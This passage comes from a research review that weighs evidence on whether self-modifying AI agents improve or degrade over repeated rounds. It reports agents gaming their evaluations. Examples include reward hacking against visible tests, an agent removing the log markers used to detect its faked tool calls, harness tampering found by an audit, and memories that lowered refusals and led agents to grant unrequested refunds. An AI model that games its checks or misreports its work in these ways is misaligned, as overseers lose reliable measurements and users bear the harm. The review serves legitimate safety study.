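- *Update-induced regression:* a new edit breaks something that previously worked.

These forms don't always occur together. A long document may do no measurable harm, while a single short sentence can break an important behaviour.

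Nie and colleagues let SkillOpt revise its instructions for spreadsheet tasks over eight rounds of training. They tested each version on 40 familiar tasks and on 40 similar tasks whose workbooks had a more complex structure. Between the fourth and eighth rounds, the score on familiar tasks rose from 54.2% to 61.7%, while the score on the complex workbooks fell from 46.7% to 37.5%. By the end, the instructions were almost 24 times their original length.

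The decline is weaker evidence than it looks. Scores fell on thirteen of the complex tasks and rose on five, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. The fourth round was also the best of the eight on those tasks, so its score was probably somewhat lucky, and later scores were likely to be lower anyway. All the results come from one training run. The final instructions were still much better than the original ones, which had scored 12.5% on the complex workbooks.

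The researchers' remedy, SkillEvoReg, temporarily hides some of the existing instructions while the updating program writes a new one, so that the new instruction doesn't depend too closely on the others. When the skill grows too complex, a language model decides whether to keep, merge, rewrite or delete the new material. Finally, the system checks for cases that the old skill handles and the new one doesn't. The table compares SkillOpt with and without SkillEvoReg after eight rounds.

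| Test | Score without | Score with | Length without (tokens) | Length with (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 47.0% | 59.3% | 6,060 | 2,341 |
| SearchQA | 80.9% | 80.4% | 7,924 | 1,833 |
| LiveMathBench | 36.4% | 30.2% | 6,749 | 1,606 |

The instructions became much shorter on all three tests, but the score clearly improved only on the spreadsheet tasks. On LiveMathBench, SkillOpt had learned to favour an option stating that a stronger result could be proved. That option was correct for 92 of the 217 test questions. SkillEvoReg weakened this preference, and those 92 questions account for 86% of its late decline. SkillOpt's higher final score may therefore partly reflect a pattern in the test rather than better mathematics.

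A second experiment studied a library of many skills. After one pass through the training tasks, agents solved 31.7% of unseen tasks. After a second pass, they solved 29.4% without SkillEvoReg and 33.3% with it. The percentages suggest there were 180 unseen tasks, which would mean agents solved four fewer tasks after the second pass without SkillEvoReg and three more with it. Differences this small could easily be chance. The experiments clearly show that repeated revision makes skills longer, but how much harm this does is less clear.

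### Weights, rollbacks and inert edits

Ordinary training and self-modification both store the effects of a flawed metric in the system. When developers train a language model against a reward model that favours long answers, the habit remains in the weights after they discard the reward model. Self-modifying agents differ because the modified agent also writes the next change. In ordinary training, people choose the data, the training algorithm and the tests, so a model that has learned to pad its answers doesn't change how its developers train the next one. This difference shrinks if developers let a model write its successor's training code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues expect that agents could eventually rewrite their own training scripts, but they did not attempt it.

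A second objection is that people can read a harness and undo changes to it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes changes to the structure around a model as typically faster and "more easily reversible" than changes to the model itself. Robeyns and colleagues likewise expect greater risks from systems that also update their weights. Reversibility weakens the premise that later tasks and versions will keep using the altered state, because a developer can restore an earlier version. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive makes this easier by recording which version produced which.

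Developers can restore an earlier copy of a model's weights too, but with a harness they can also remove a single bad edit and keep the good ones. First they have to find the bad edit. Suppose they suspect an edit of lowering an agent's performance from 50% to 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, they would need to test the agent with and without the edit on about 4,400 tasks each. Using the same tasks for both versions could reduce that number, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. Reading the edits also becomes harder as they accumulate. In the spreadsheet experiment, the number of conditional lines in the instructions grew from one to 85. If developers instead restore a version from before the suspect edit, they lose every useful change made since.

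The retained edits may also be inert. The useless edits in the 20-edit example had no effect on performance, and a tool that an agent never calls may take up only a little storage. If most retained edits are like this, they barely affect the agent's later work. This objection weakens the premise that inherited state influences later tasks and changes. It is the most serious of the three because how much harm retained edits do has to be measured and can't be inferred from the structure of the loop.

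However, a small test doesn't reliably separate edits that have no effect from harmful ones. If the record is 34 out of 60, an edit that leaves the agent's true performance at 50% has a 12% chance of beating it, and an edit that lowers true performance to 47% still has a 5% chance. The loop will therefore sometimes keep harmful edits, especially if the agent tries hundreds of them.

An edit can also influence later edits without affecting the agent's performance on any task. Robeyns and colleagues found that their agent's early ideas often led to variations on the same theme, and that poor ones, such as a fixation on caching open files, often lowered the quality of later ideas. This happened even though the archive recorded which ideas had failed.

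## Do self-modifying agents improve on tasks they were not selected on?

After many rounds of self-modification, an agent may score higher because it has become better at the work, because it has picked up details that help only on the benchmark's own tasks, or because the loop has made more attempts at those tasks. Testing the agent on new tasks can show whether its gains carry over, and giving the original agent the same number of attempts can show how much of the gain comes from the extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes both comparisons, which were missing from the earlier studies it examined.

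### Five attempts or five harnesses

The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, with three language models. The original harness gave the model a single tool, for running commands. Each method then had five attempts at every task:

- *Parallel sampling* makes five separate attempts with the original harness.
- *Sequential refinement* also keeps the original harness, but each attempt starts from a summary of the one before.
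- *Harness evolution* rewrites one harness, shared by all the tasks, after each round.
- *Harness scaling* rewrites a separate harness for each task.

In one version of the experiment, the methods had no access to the benchmark's tests, so the model had to judge its own work. In the other, the methods received the test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The table gives averages over the three models.

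| Method | Solved without test results | Solved in any of five attempts, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Nearly all of the apparent gain from harness evolution came from making more attempts at each task. When test results were available, harness evolution gained 11 points over a single attempt by the original agent, while five attempts with the original harness gained 14. With one attempt per task, the evolved harness solved 69.7%, about two points more than the original, even though these were the tasks that had guided its changes.

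This comparison puts harness evolution at a disadvantage in one respect. A developer does the rewriting once and can then use the harness on thousands of later tasks, whereas parallel sampling takes five times as much compute on every task and needs a reliable way to recognise a success. Harness evolution could still be worthwhile if the new harness helped with later tasks.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Compared with the original harness on those 34 tasks, the evolved one scored 1.2 points higher with Claude Opus 4.6, the same with GPT-5.4 and 1.4 points lower with GPT-5.4 mini. Both harnesses averaged 63.2%.

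An average gain of zero on 34 tasks doesn't rule out a useful improvement. Each harness's average comes from about 204 attempts across the three models, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of almost five points if the attempts are independent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting, but the results support the simpler conclusion that five rounds of rewriting barely improved the harness. Overfitting requires a gain on the original tasks that fails to carry over, and the single-attempt gain in the experiment on all 89 tasks was only two points. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, so it had more opportunity both to improve and to overfit.

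### Adapting a harness to one game

Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspected that a better harness could add little on Terminal-Bench, because a model with just a command line and a short prompt can already do most of the tasks it is capable of. They therefore turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and goal by trial and error, and scores more for finishing levels in few actions relative to people.

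This time the agents started from a well-engineered harness and were allowed 2,000 actions on each of the 25 public games. One agent kept its harness fixed and refined its play. A second could rewrite its memory while playing, and a third could also write new skills and tools.

| What the agent could change during the game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
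| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Giving the agents full freedom to rewrite the harness raised the average score by about 80% with both models. With Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose on 19 games and fell on four. The agents' tools included one that compares two successive screens to show what an action changed. On five longer simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the same approach raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

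The comparison on ARC-AGI-3 is fair, since all the agents had the same number of actions. But the self-modifying agent rewrote its harness for each game while playing it, and its score is the best it achieved on that game. Nobody froze the harness after one game and tested it on another. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say they sought the best performance on each game, not a single harness that transfers. If the goal is only to win one particular game, the score measures that goal directly, so there is no proxy to overfit. For a company that wants a better general agent, the results show that agents benefit from being able to take notes and build tools during a task, but not whether the notes and tools are worth keeping afterwards.

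### What overfitted skills contain

In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested how much of a skill's training gain carries over to new tasks of the same kind. They compared six methods on six benchmarks, producing 36 final skills. Five of the methods, including SkillOpt and GEPA, revise a skill over up to 20 rounds. In the sixth, the model writes a skill once and never changes it. Every method used the same model and the same division of tasks, and the researchers ran the test tasks only after each method had produced its final skill.

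Of the 36 skills, 21 scored higher on the training tasks than the agent did with no skill. Five of these kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Averaged over the 21 skills, a training gain of 8.4 points became a test gain of 4.5, so roughly half carried over. The proportion varied greatly between benchmarks. On three of them, all six methods had improved in training:

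| Benchmark | Average training gain (points) | Average test gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, clinicians' questions | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench, spreadsheet editing | 13.8 | 4.6 |

The largest training gains shrank the most on the test tasks. Similarity between training and test tasks doesn't obviously explain this pattern, because nearly all of the gain on HealthBench carried over to a test on medical specialties that were absent from training.

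Ten of the 36 skills made the agent perform worse on the test tasks than it did without a skill. The worst case was on RBioBench, where agents write programs to analyse clinical and biological data. SkillOpt's final skill there cut even the training score from 42.5% to 15%.

The skills that transferred badly tended to turn the solution to one task into a rule for all of them. One skill specified column names and an output file as if every spreadsheet had them. Another imposed the same checklist whatever the task required. In its ninth round on RBioBench, SkillOpt changed an instruction to create summary files when required so that it called for one on every task. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5. An earlier edit in the same run added general checks, such as verifying that all required files existed. It raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test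 score by 10. Piao and colleagues present these as examples and did not count how often each pattern occurs.

Given only the text of two finished skills, a language model picked the one that tested better 86% of the time. It was much worse at predicting the effect of a single edit, and judged both of the RBioBench edits harmful. A developer who inspects each change before accepting it may therefore miss the ones that cause problems later.

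The test sets contained only 17 to 40 tasks, so a single task moves a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points, and the label "kept part of its gain" means little for any one skill. The averages across the six benchmarks are more reliable. The skill written once raised the test score by an average of 2.2 points, and the five methods that kept revising raised it by an average of 1.5. GEPA accounts for much of this difference, which is small enough to be due to chance. But the results give no sign that repeated revision was worth the effort, which is a separate problem from overfitting.

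Piao and colleagues propose keeping only a general guide on how to write skills, and having the model write a new skill for each task and then discard it. This method had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. Unlike the other methods, it also let the agent check its output and try once more, so, as in the Terminal-Bench experiment, some of the advantage may come from the extra attempt.

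### Optimising the same agent twice

Developers rarely stop after one round of improvement. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested what happens when an optimiser returns to an agent it has already changed. They gave each optimiser 200 attempts on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then added 10 new tasks and tested the agent without further changes, before giving the optimiser another 200 attempts on all 22.

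The researchers tested GEPA, which edited only the instructions; Meta Harness, which edits the harness code; and their own company's RELAI-VCL, which can edit either. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could previously solve. The published transfer scores combine old and new tasks, but subtracting the results for the first 12 tasks gives the scores on the new tasks alone.

| Optimiser | 12 original tasks, after round one | 10 new tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round two |
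|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 77.3% |

Only the column for new tasks measures generalisation, because all 22 tasks guided the second round. On the new tasks, GEPA's agent did worse than the original while the other two did better. These figures are the least certain in the table, because each comes from 20 attempts. GEPA's agent succeeded in three fewer attempts than the original, and Meta Harness's agent succeeded in four more.

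Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi credit RELAI-VCL's success to its rule against edits that break already solved tasks, and suggest that the rule also filters out narrow shortcuts. But Meta Harness, which lacks this rule, succeeded in one more of the 20 attempts on new tasks. Its two accepted edits were general repairs, such as better handling of malformed commands, which suggests that the content of an edit mattered more than the rule for accepting it.

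The second round of Meta Harness is hard to interpret because the paper states that every new candidate did worse than the existing agent, but also describes a candidate that the optimiser accepted. If the optimiser kept the old agent, the drop from 68.2% to 59.1% on the 22 tasks was due to chance. If it adopted the new candidate, its acceptance test accepted a worse one.

### When the accepted gains are not real

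An agent's scores on an acceptance test can keep rising after the agent has stopped improving. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (Haipeng Wang, 2026) compared gains on the acceptance test with gains on fresh tasks. The agent bought products in WebShop, a simulated online shop, using a library of small plug-ins that set price limits and decided which search results to read. A language model proposed changes to the plug-ins, and the loop kept a change only if it raised the average reward on 20 validation tasks. Over six runs, the gain on the acceptance test was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the reward on 60 fresh tasks fell by 0.049.

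Lucky changes, like the 20 useless edits, could produce this pattern, but the figures are weak evidence because they come from one model and one kind of task and have no error bars. Two noisy averages can easily fall on opposite sides of zero, although Haipeng Wang argues that noise could not produce opposite signs at these sizes. The paper's run records show accepted changes adding about 0.04 each to the validation reward, so it is unclear what the +0.006 is an average of.

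*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) reports much more data, from thousands of runs with three leading models. These agents repeatedly rewrote other programs rather than their own harnesses, but the loop was similar. Each agent saw its score on public evaluations, and the researchers also scored each program on hidden ones. On KernelBench, where the task is to speed up programs for graphics chips, 73.8% of optimisations raised the visible score without raising the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, a set of difficult scheduling and planning problems, the proportion was 46.8%.

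This happened more often the longer the agents worked. The proportion rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, as one would expect if agents under more optimisation pressure fit the visible evaluations more closely. The percentages don't show how large the gaps were. Luck also affects them in both directions, since a useless change will sometimes raise the hidden score and a small real improvement will sometimes fail to.

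Visible tests can also become too easy to guide a loop. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a simple file reader to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests used several features together, as a real user would. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones with each of three search strategies. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but faults in how a program's parts interact could also produce a gap, even if the agent had not tried to game the tests. Whatever the cause, a loop that accepted new versions based on the visible tests would have little basis for choosing between them.

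### Transfer across models, languages and domains

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents papers both report that their systems' improvements carried over when tested outside the setting in which they evolved. These results are the main response to the criticism that self-modification only fits agents to a benchmark, but the tests address different parts of that criticism.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the coding agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on other language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. It still did better than the original agent, which shows that the new tools didn't merely compensate for one model's quirks. But the tasks came from the same benchmark, so any details of the harness fitted to that benchmark would have carried over to the new models.

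The test across programming languages gives stronger evidence. An agent that had evolved only on Python tasks also improved on tasks in languages such as Rust, C++ and Go, which had played no part in the selection. Rules specific to Python could not explain this gain, but a new way of viewing and editing files could, because it would help in any language.

One of the evolved agent's improvements on SWE-bench was to make several attempts and choose among them, but neither test gave the original agent extra attempts. Repeated sampling is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 20% to 50% on that benchmark. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues let a model choose among five of its own attempts without seeing the tests, the average score rose by only four points, although they used newer models and other tasks. The low starting point may matter more, since the original agent had a crude editing tool,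 a weakness that human designers of coding agents had already fixed. Repairing such a weakness is a real improvement and should transfer, but it doesn't show that the loop would help an agent that already had good tools.

Hyperagents makes the more ambitious claim that the ability to improve can itself transfer. The evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which an inherited editing procedure led to a much better mathematics grader than the original program did. The controls suit this claim, because both programs had the same number of rounds and the researchers also transferred the editing code on its own. However, the loop received feedback on mathematics grading during those rounds, so the result shows how quickly an agent can be improved in a new domain but provides little evidence of how well it works there before those rounds.

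### Improvement on a fixed budget

The best answer to both criticisms comes from Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work for Weco AI and tested their own system, AIDE², which rewrites the code of a research agent. That agent tries to improve programs for machine learning, planning problems and agent design. Every version of the agent had the same dollar budget per task for the language model and computing, so it could not score higher by spending more. The agent saw only a public score while working. AIDE² used the private scores of each version's finished solutions to decide which versions to keep.

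In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and its private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Luck could produce the repeated acceptances that Srikanth and colleagues treat as evidence of sustained improvement. By the calculation used for the 20 useless edits, a loop that tried 99 useless rewrites would be expected to accept about four, which is close to the average of the three runs. The private score was also not an independent measure, because the loop had selected on it.

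The stronger evidence is that the final agent did better than the original on all four outside benchmarks, which played no part in the selection. It also matched or exceeded an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years, so the loop had done more than restore features missing from a simple starting point. One of the benchmarks was a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the selection tasks. The evolved agents found the same kind of improvement to the forecasting program in all three runs, while the original agent and the engineers' agent each found it at most once.

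The later gains were less consistent. Srikanth and colleagues also tested the version accepted at step 47, before the last two accepted rewrites. Those two rewrites raised the private score, but the step 47 version did better than the final agent on two of the four benchmarks, including weather forecasting.

A separate test on programs for graphics chips measured how often agents raised the visible score without a matching gain on hidden evaluations. The rate of this reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. If the loop had been selecting agents that exploit their scores, the rate would be expected to rise. Hiding the private scores from the research agent may partly explain the fall, because fitting solutions to the public score would not have helped a version get selected.

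AIDE² provides weaker evidence that improvements build on one another. In the main run, the engineers' agent wrote the rewrites. When Srikanth and colleagues had one of the evolved agents write them instead, it also produced rewrites that the loop accepted, but they could not tell whether it was better at this than the engineers' agent. Finding out would have taken more runs than they had the resources for.

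## Tampered evaluations that later versions inherit

AIDE² selected agents using private scores that the agents never saw. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could rewrite the code that produced the log used to evaluate them.

### A perfect score without the log markers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to reduce false claims of tool use. When the agent's language model had a very long history in its prompt, it sometimes wrote a command and its result as plain text without running the command. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run them.

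To detect this, the harness put special markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. Each version of the agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points on each. The first point was for avoiding imitated calls, and the second was for using tools every time the harness called the model.

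The system ran for 150 rounds. Version 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67 (the average of 2, 2 and 1). Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and then tried several ways to stop the false claims, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output if no tool had run. This removes a false statement but doesn't make the model run the tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count version 96 as a partial solution.

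Version 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits, but it had not fixed the underlying problem. It had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check had nothing to detect.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself. They found this kind of evasion more often when the functions were visible, though they give no rates. Hiding the functions therefore reduced the evasion but did not prevent it in version 114. The agent may not have intended to deceive anyone, since a comment in its code describes the edit as a switch to a "structured format". A loop that selects on the score would favour such an edit whether or not it was deliberate. Other things being equal, version 114 was more likely than version 96 to become a parent of later versions.

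The argument that damage can outlast a benchmark depends on agents being able to inherit code that runs or records their evaluation. Version 114 shows that this is possible even when the agent cannot change the check itself. The paper doesn't report what version 114's descendants did, so it doesn't show whether the missing markers led to false results in later rounds.

### Five roles and seven obligations

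One case can't show how common such edits are. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the published records of five systems for *harness tampering*, meaning changes to a harness that make an agent appear better without improving it, or that break a rule about how the process should work.

They label each finding by the part of the loop in which it occurs and by the obligation it breaks. The loop has five functional roles, shown here with simple examples of tampering:

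- *Execution* loads and runs a version of the agent. An edit might give the new version twice the permitted time.
- *Evaluation* turns the output into a score. An edit might count blank answers as correct.
- *Selection* decides which versions to keep. An edit might keep the newest version even when its score falls.
- *Recording* saves versions, results and decisions. An edit might change a score after the evaluation has finished.
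- *Propagation* supplies code, records or memories to later rounds. An edit might pass on only the successful runs.

The obligations are conditions the process has to meet. In the table, the overwritten accuracy example comes from the paper, and the others are illustrations.

| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | A score for repairing software checks only that the program starts |
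| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The harness saves the accuracy as 100%, whatever the result |
| Procedural integrity | An edit respects the procedure for a calculation or decision | The harness reports the best of three runs when the rules require the average |
| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions stay within what the agent may do and read | The agent opens the held-out answers |
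| Protected artefact and state integrity | Protected objects keep their contents | The agent rewrites a test file that it was told to leave alone |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries the right version, run and source | The harness files one version's score under another version |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | The harness drops failed tasks before it calculates the average |

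These categories can overlap. Version 114's edit was a failure of recording, but it could also count as a breach of protected state, because the agent had been told to leave the markers alone, or as a failure of completeness, because the log lacked something the check needed.

### An audit of published runs

Real edits aren't labelled as tampering or legitimate, so Wang, Zhang and Shao first tested several language models as auditors on planted cases. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also created the cases by inserting pairs of edits into recorded changes from three of the systems. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation.

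For the audit, the researchers chose GPT-5.6 Luna, which was cheap for its accuracy. When it wasn't told where the planted edits were, it found 74.9% of the tampered ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. It then examined every iteration of the main published runs.

Besides Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the audit covered ADAS, in which a fixed program designs new agents, and AFlow, which searches for better sequences of model calls. It also covered ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its working files but does not evolve its own harness.

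| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column gives averages over several runs. To calculate them, the researchers traced the ancestors of each best agent and counted the findings that were still active. ADAS's published records don't show which agent descended from which.

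In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after runs of 80 to 100 iterations. AFlow and ScientistOne ran for at most 20 iterations, so their agents had fewer chances to accumulate findings. Some of AFlow's final agents had no findings in their ancestry.

The kind of tampering also differed between systems. Evaluation accounted for 59% of the findings in Hyperagents, while recording accounted for 30% in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Provenance was the most common breach in AFlow, at 48%, but AFlow had only 21 findings. These breakdowns are less reliable than the totals, because Luna identified the correct role for only 40% of all the planted tampering, which is just over half of the planted cases it found.

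### Errors, carelessness and intent

Luna's error rate on planted cases applies to a single edit, but an iteration can contain many. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits and Luna wrongly flagged each with a probability of 6.3%, the chance of at least one false finding would be 48%. The true effect is probably smaller, since the planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering and most real edits do not. But false alarms could still explain part of the high rates, and part of the difference between systems that make large changes and those that make small ones. Missed cases lower the measured rates. Wang, Zhang and Shao also inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the main paper doesn't report how many they confirmed.

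Luna can correctly flag an edit that was not an attempt to raise the score, because Wang, Zhang and Shao chose to define the categories without reference to the model's intent or to whether the edit benefited the new version. A careless edit that files a result under the wrong version number counts as a breach of provenance, even if it lowers the agent's score. The audit therefore gives an upper estimate of deliberate tampering among the edits Luna flagged correctly, and little indication of how many of those edits inflated a result.

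The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when agents modify their evaluators, a reported gain may reflect the changed test instead of better behaviour. Nobody has measured how much of the published gains in these five systems came from changed tests. The share may be small for Hyperagents, despite the many findings about evaluation. Agents in its main experiments could not change how the system scored them, so many of the edits behind those findings probably affected only evaluation code that the agents had written for their own use.

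Persistence also does not show that tampering helped an edit survive. At the average rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine, three iterations would produce about 3.5 findings. In Hyperagents, five or six iterations would produce 5.2. If the best agents had more ancestors than that, their lineages contained fewer active findings than the average rate would predict. The results are consistent with most of these edits having no effect on selection.

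The audit thus supports two parts of the persistent-state argument. Agents edit code that runs or records evaluations, and later versions can inherit those edits for a long time. The audit doesn't show that the loop kept the edits because they raised the score.

### A habit that outlasted its benchmark

A more direct way to test whether a metric's effects last is to replace it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave self-modifying coding agents a deliberately faulty benchmark that rewarded an unsafe habit. They then let the agents keep evolving on other benchmarks and checked whether the habit appeared in ordinary tasks that did not call for it.

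Roesner and Kohno altered one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's internal prompts for the experiment. The original prompt asks for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and in preliminary runs the system had not produced the kind of tool that could carry the habit. The result for this system therefore concerns whether the habit persists in a modified version and doesn't show that the original would acquire it. The other two systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents, kept their original prompts.

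The table gives the number of solutions, out of 30, that showed the habit after further evolution.

| Benchmark used for further evolution | Altered Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same faulty benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| A clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with one added task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark that penalised the habit | 8 | 0 | 0 |

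Agents that evolved only on the clean version never showed the habit, so the earlier benchmark had caused it. Switching to a clean benchmark did not remove the habit, because the clean tasks did not penalise it. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine scored perfectly on the clean benchmark but still showed the habit in 28 of 30 solutions to other tasks.

This evidence partly answers the objection that retained edits may be inert, because an edit can have no visible effect on a benchmark and still affect nearly everything the agent produces elsewhere. It also supports the claims that a loop writes what raised the score into the agent's state and that the agent uses this state on later tasks. The evidence comes from only a few agents and a benchmark that the researchers designed to instil a habit, so it doesn't show how often an accidentally flawed benchmark would instil one.

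A benchmark that penalised the habit worked much better, but Roesner and Kohno had designed it knowing exactly what they needed to remove. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent made its instruction conditional, and the altered Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the old one and sometimes used it.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a model whose weights retained a tendency, learned during training, to exploit a faulty reward. When the researchers replaced this reward with a correct one, the exploitation stopped, but direct probes could still bring out the tendency almost as strongly as when the faulty reward continued (0.71 compared with 0.78 on their measure). After they restored the faulty reward, the exploitation quickly returned. A good score under a corrected metric is therefore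 weak evidence that training has removed what the model learned from the old one.

### Losses that an honest test accepts

The benchmark in Roesner and Kohno's experiment rewarded the wrong behaviour, so the agents did not have to falsify a score. An agent can also get worse under a benchmark that is accurate but incomplete. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for tests with a time limit.

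For example, suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks but is too slow to finish any within the time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes the agent fast enough to finish one of these tasks but unable to solve another. After ten updates the agent scores 10, but it can solve only those ten tasks, even with unlimited time. Every update passed an acceptance test that measured the change in score without error.

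The final agent is better for a user who needs answers within the limit. For a user who can wait, each accepted update has made the agent worse, and the next update starts with an agent that has fewer abilities. The theorem proves that such a sequence exists but does not show that real agents are likely to follow one. Even so, protecting the scorer from tampering and eliminating luck would not prevent this decline.

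### Memories and tools

An agent can carry harmful lessons forward without rewriting its program. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested three language models on series of ten word games in which they could look up the hidden solution. The models remembered earlier games in the series. They often took several games to discover the exploit, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. The researchers did not test models with their memory erased after the first exploit, so some of the repetition may have occurred because a model was more inclined to cheat in some series than in others.

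*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied more varied effects. In one experiment, a coding agent distilled strategies from three rounds of work on SWE-bench Verified, then consulted them when it received requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them. The software benchmark did not measure refusals, so refusing less often would not have lowered the agent's score.

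The comparison shows that the stored text changed the agent's behaviour, but not which part of the text was responsible. Any long passage about solving coding tasks might make the model more likely to write code. A control with unrelated notes of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

In another experiment, Shao, Ren and colleagues gave agents memories of past actions and the ratings those actions had received. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated whatever had earned good ratings even when this harmed the user or the business. For example, a service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested. Without the memories, no model made such choices. Because the researchers wrote the memories to contain a misleading pattern, the rate doesn't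 show how often such patterns arise in practice.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent built up its own memory. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly deteriorated. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with success. This is only one simulation, with ten test queries at each check, but it shows how an agent can learn a lasting rule from a single misleading rating.

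The evidence about tools is less clear. Shao, Ren and colleagues gave agents based on eight models a harmless task that might lead them to write a reusable tool, then a similar task in which careless use of the tool could cause a security problem. On average, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases. The stored tool was itself unsafe in 34.5% of all cases, and the agent used a sound tool unsafely in 31%. Only the unsafe tools are clearly defects carried over from the earlier task. The main results also include no comparison with agents that did the second task from scratch, and those agents might have made the same mistakes.

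Telling the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of harmful choices in the ratings experiment fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both remained far from their levels without memory.

These experiments support the claim that agents use inherited state on later tasks, and in the service simulation a rating became part of that state. They provide less evidence that corrupted state makes an agent worse at improving itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* proposes repeating such studies with both an unchanged and a revised updating procedure. If the harm were the same with both, the inherited state would be enough to explain it. If the harm were greater with the revised procedure, the agent would also have become worse at choosing which experiences to keep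 and reuse.

### An agent that repaired its evaluation

An agent with access to evaluation code may use it to repair the evaluation. Srikanth and colleagues found that the final agent of the main AIDE² run, in which the rate of reward hacking fell, had patched a faulty scoring script. On one task, a single failed test case had made the script crash on all the others, and the patch confined the failure to that case.

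The agent had also acquired and kept a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on later runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice.

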